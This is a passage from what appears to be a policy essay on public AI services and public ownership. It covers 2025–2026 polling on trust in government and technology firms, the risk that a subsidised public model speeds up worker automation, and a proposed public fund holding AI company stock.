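In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 about who they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an option, more than half preferred a partnership, either between countries or between government and business, to the US government or private firms alone. This gives some support to the kind of pooling that Taylor and Tan want.

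Many Americans distrust both the government and big technology companies. In December 2025, 55 per cent had little or no trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, according to Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026). Yet Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that voters feared big technology companies more than big government. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 49 per cent said the government should have the final say in disputes with AI companies over safety, and 15 per cent preferred the companies.

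Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) concludes that voters want the government to protect people from AI companies, but not to run the industry. That conclusion goes beyond the report's published questions, which are mostly about jobs and the cost of living. None of these newer polls included a question about whether people want a government AI service, so it is unknown whether the support found in 2023 has lasted.

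### Would public AI replace workers faster?

A cheap public service could put workers at greater risk, because employers can use it too. In the layoff model, a subsidy that cut the price of AI from 0.3 to 0.2 would lead ten competing firms to automate 76.5 per cent of their tasks instead of 66.5 per cent. The subsidy has the opposite effect to the automation tax. For now, Apertus is too weak to threaten most jobs, but it translates routine documents well, and some people earn their living from that work.

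Terms of use probably couldn't prevent this. People who download Apertus have to accept an acceptable use policy, and a government could add a rule against replacing staff. A company hosting the model could close the account of an employer it caught breaking the rule. But it couldn't do anything about a downloaded copy, and the employer could also switch to Qwen.

A government has more control over its own offices. It could promise to retrain and keep staff whose work a public model takes over, and require the same of contractors and grant recipients. Neither measure would depend on which model an employer used. A government could also give people starting a business free access to the public model and charge large firms the full cost, which would help some displaced workers without subsidising their replacement.

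Public ownership could reach workers more directly than a public service. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making the largest AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Verasight told half its poll respondents that the plan was Sanders's, and the other half only that "a Senator" had proposed it. Support was 64 per cent in the first group and 69 per cent in the second. According to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026), critics say that seizing shares would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad, and that support may fall once people hear about the trade-offs.

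Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion. If it paid out 4 per cent a year, each of roughly 340 million Americans would get about $820, which would help but would not replace a clerk's wages. The fund would also give the government a reason to protect AI companies' profits. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues saw in a state that depends on AI revenue would remain even if citizens received a share.
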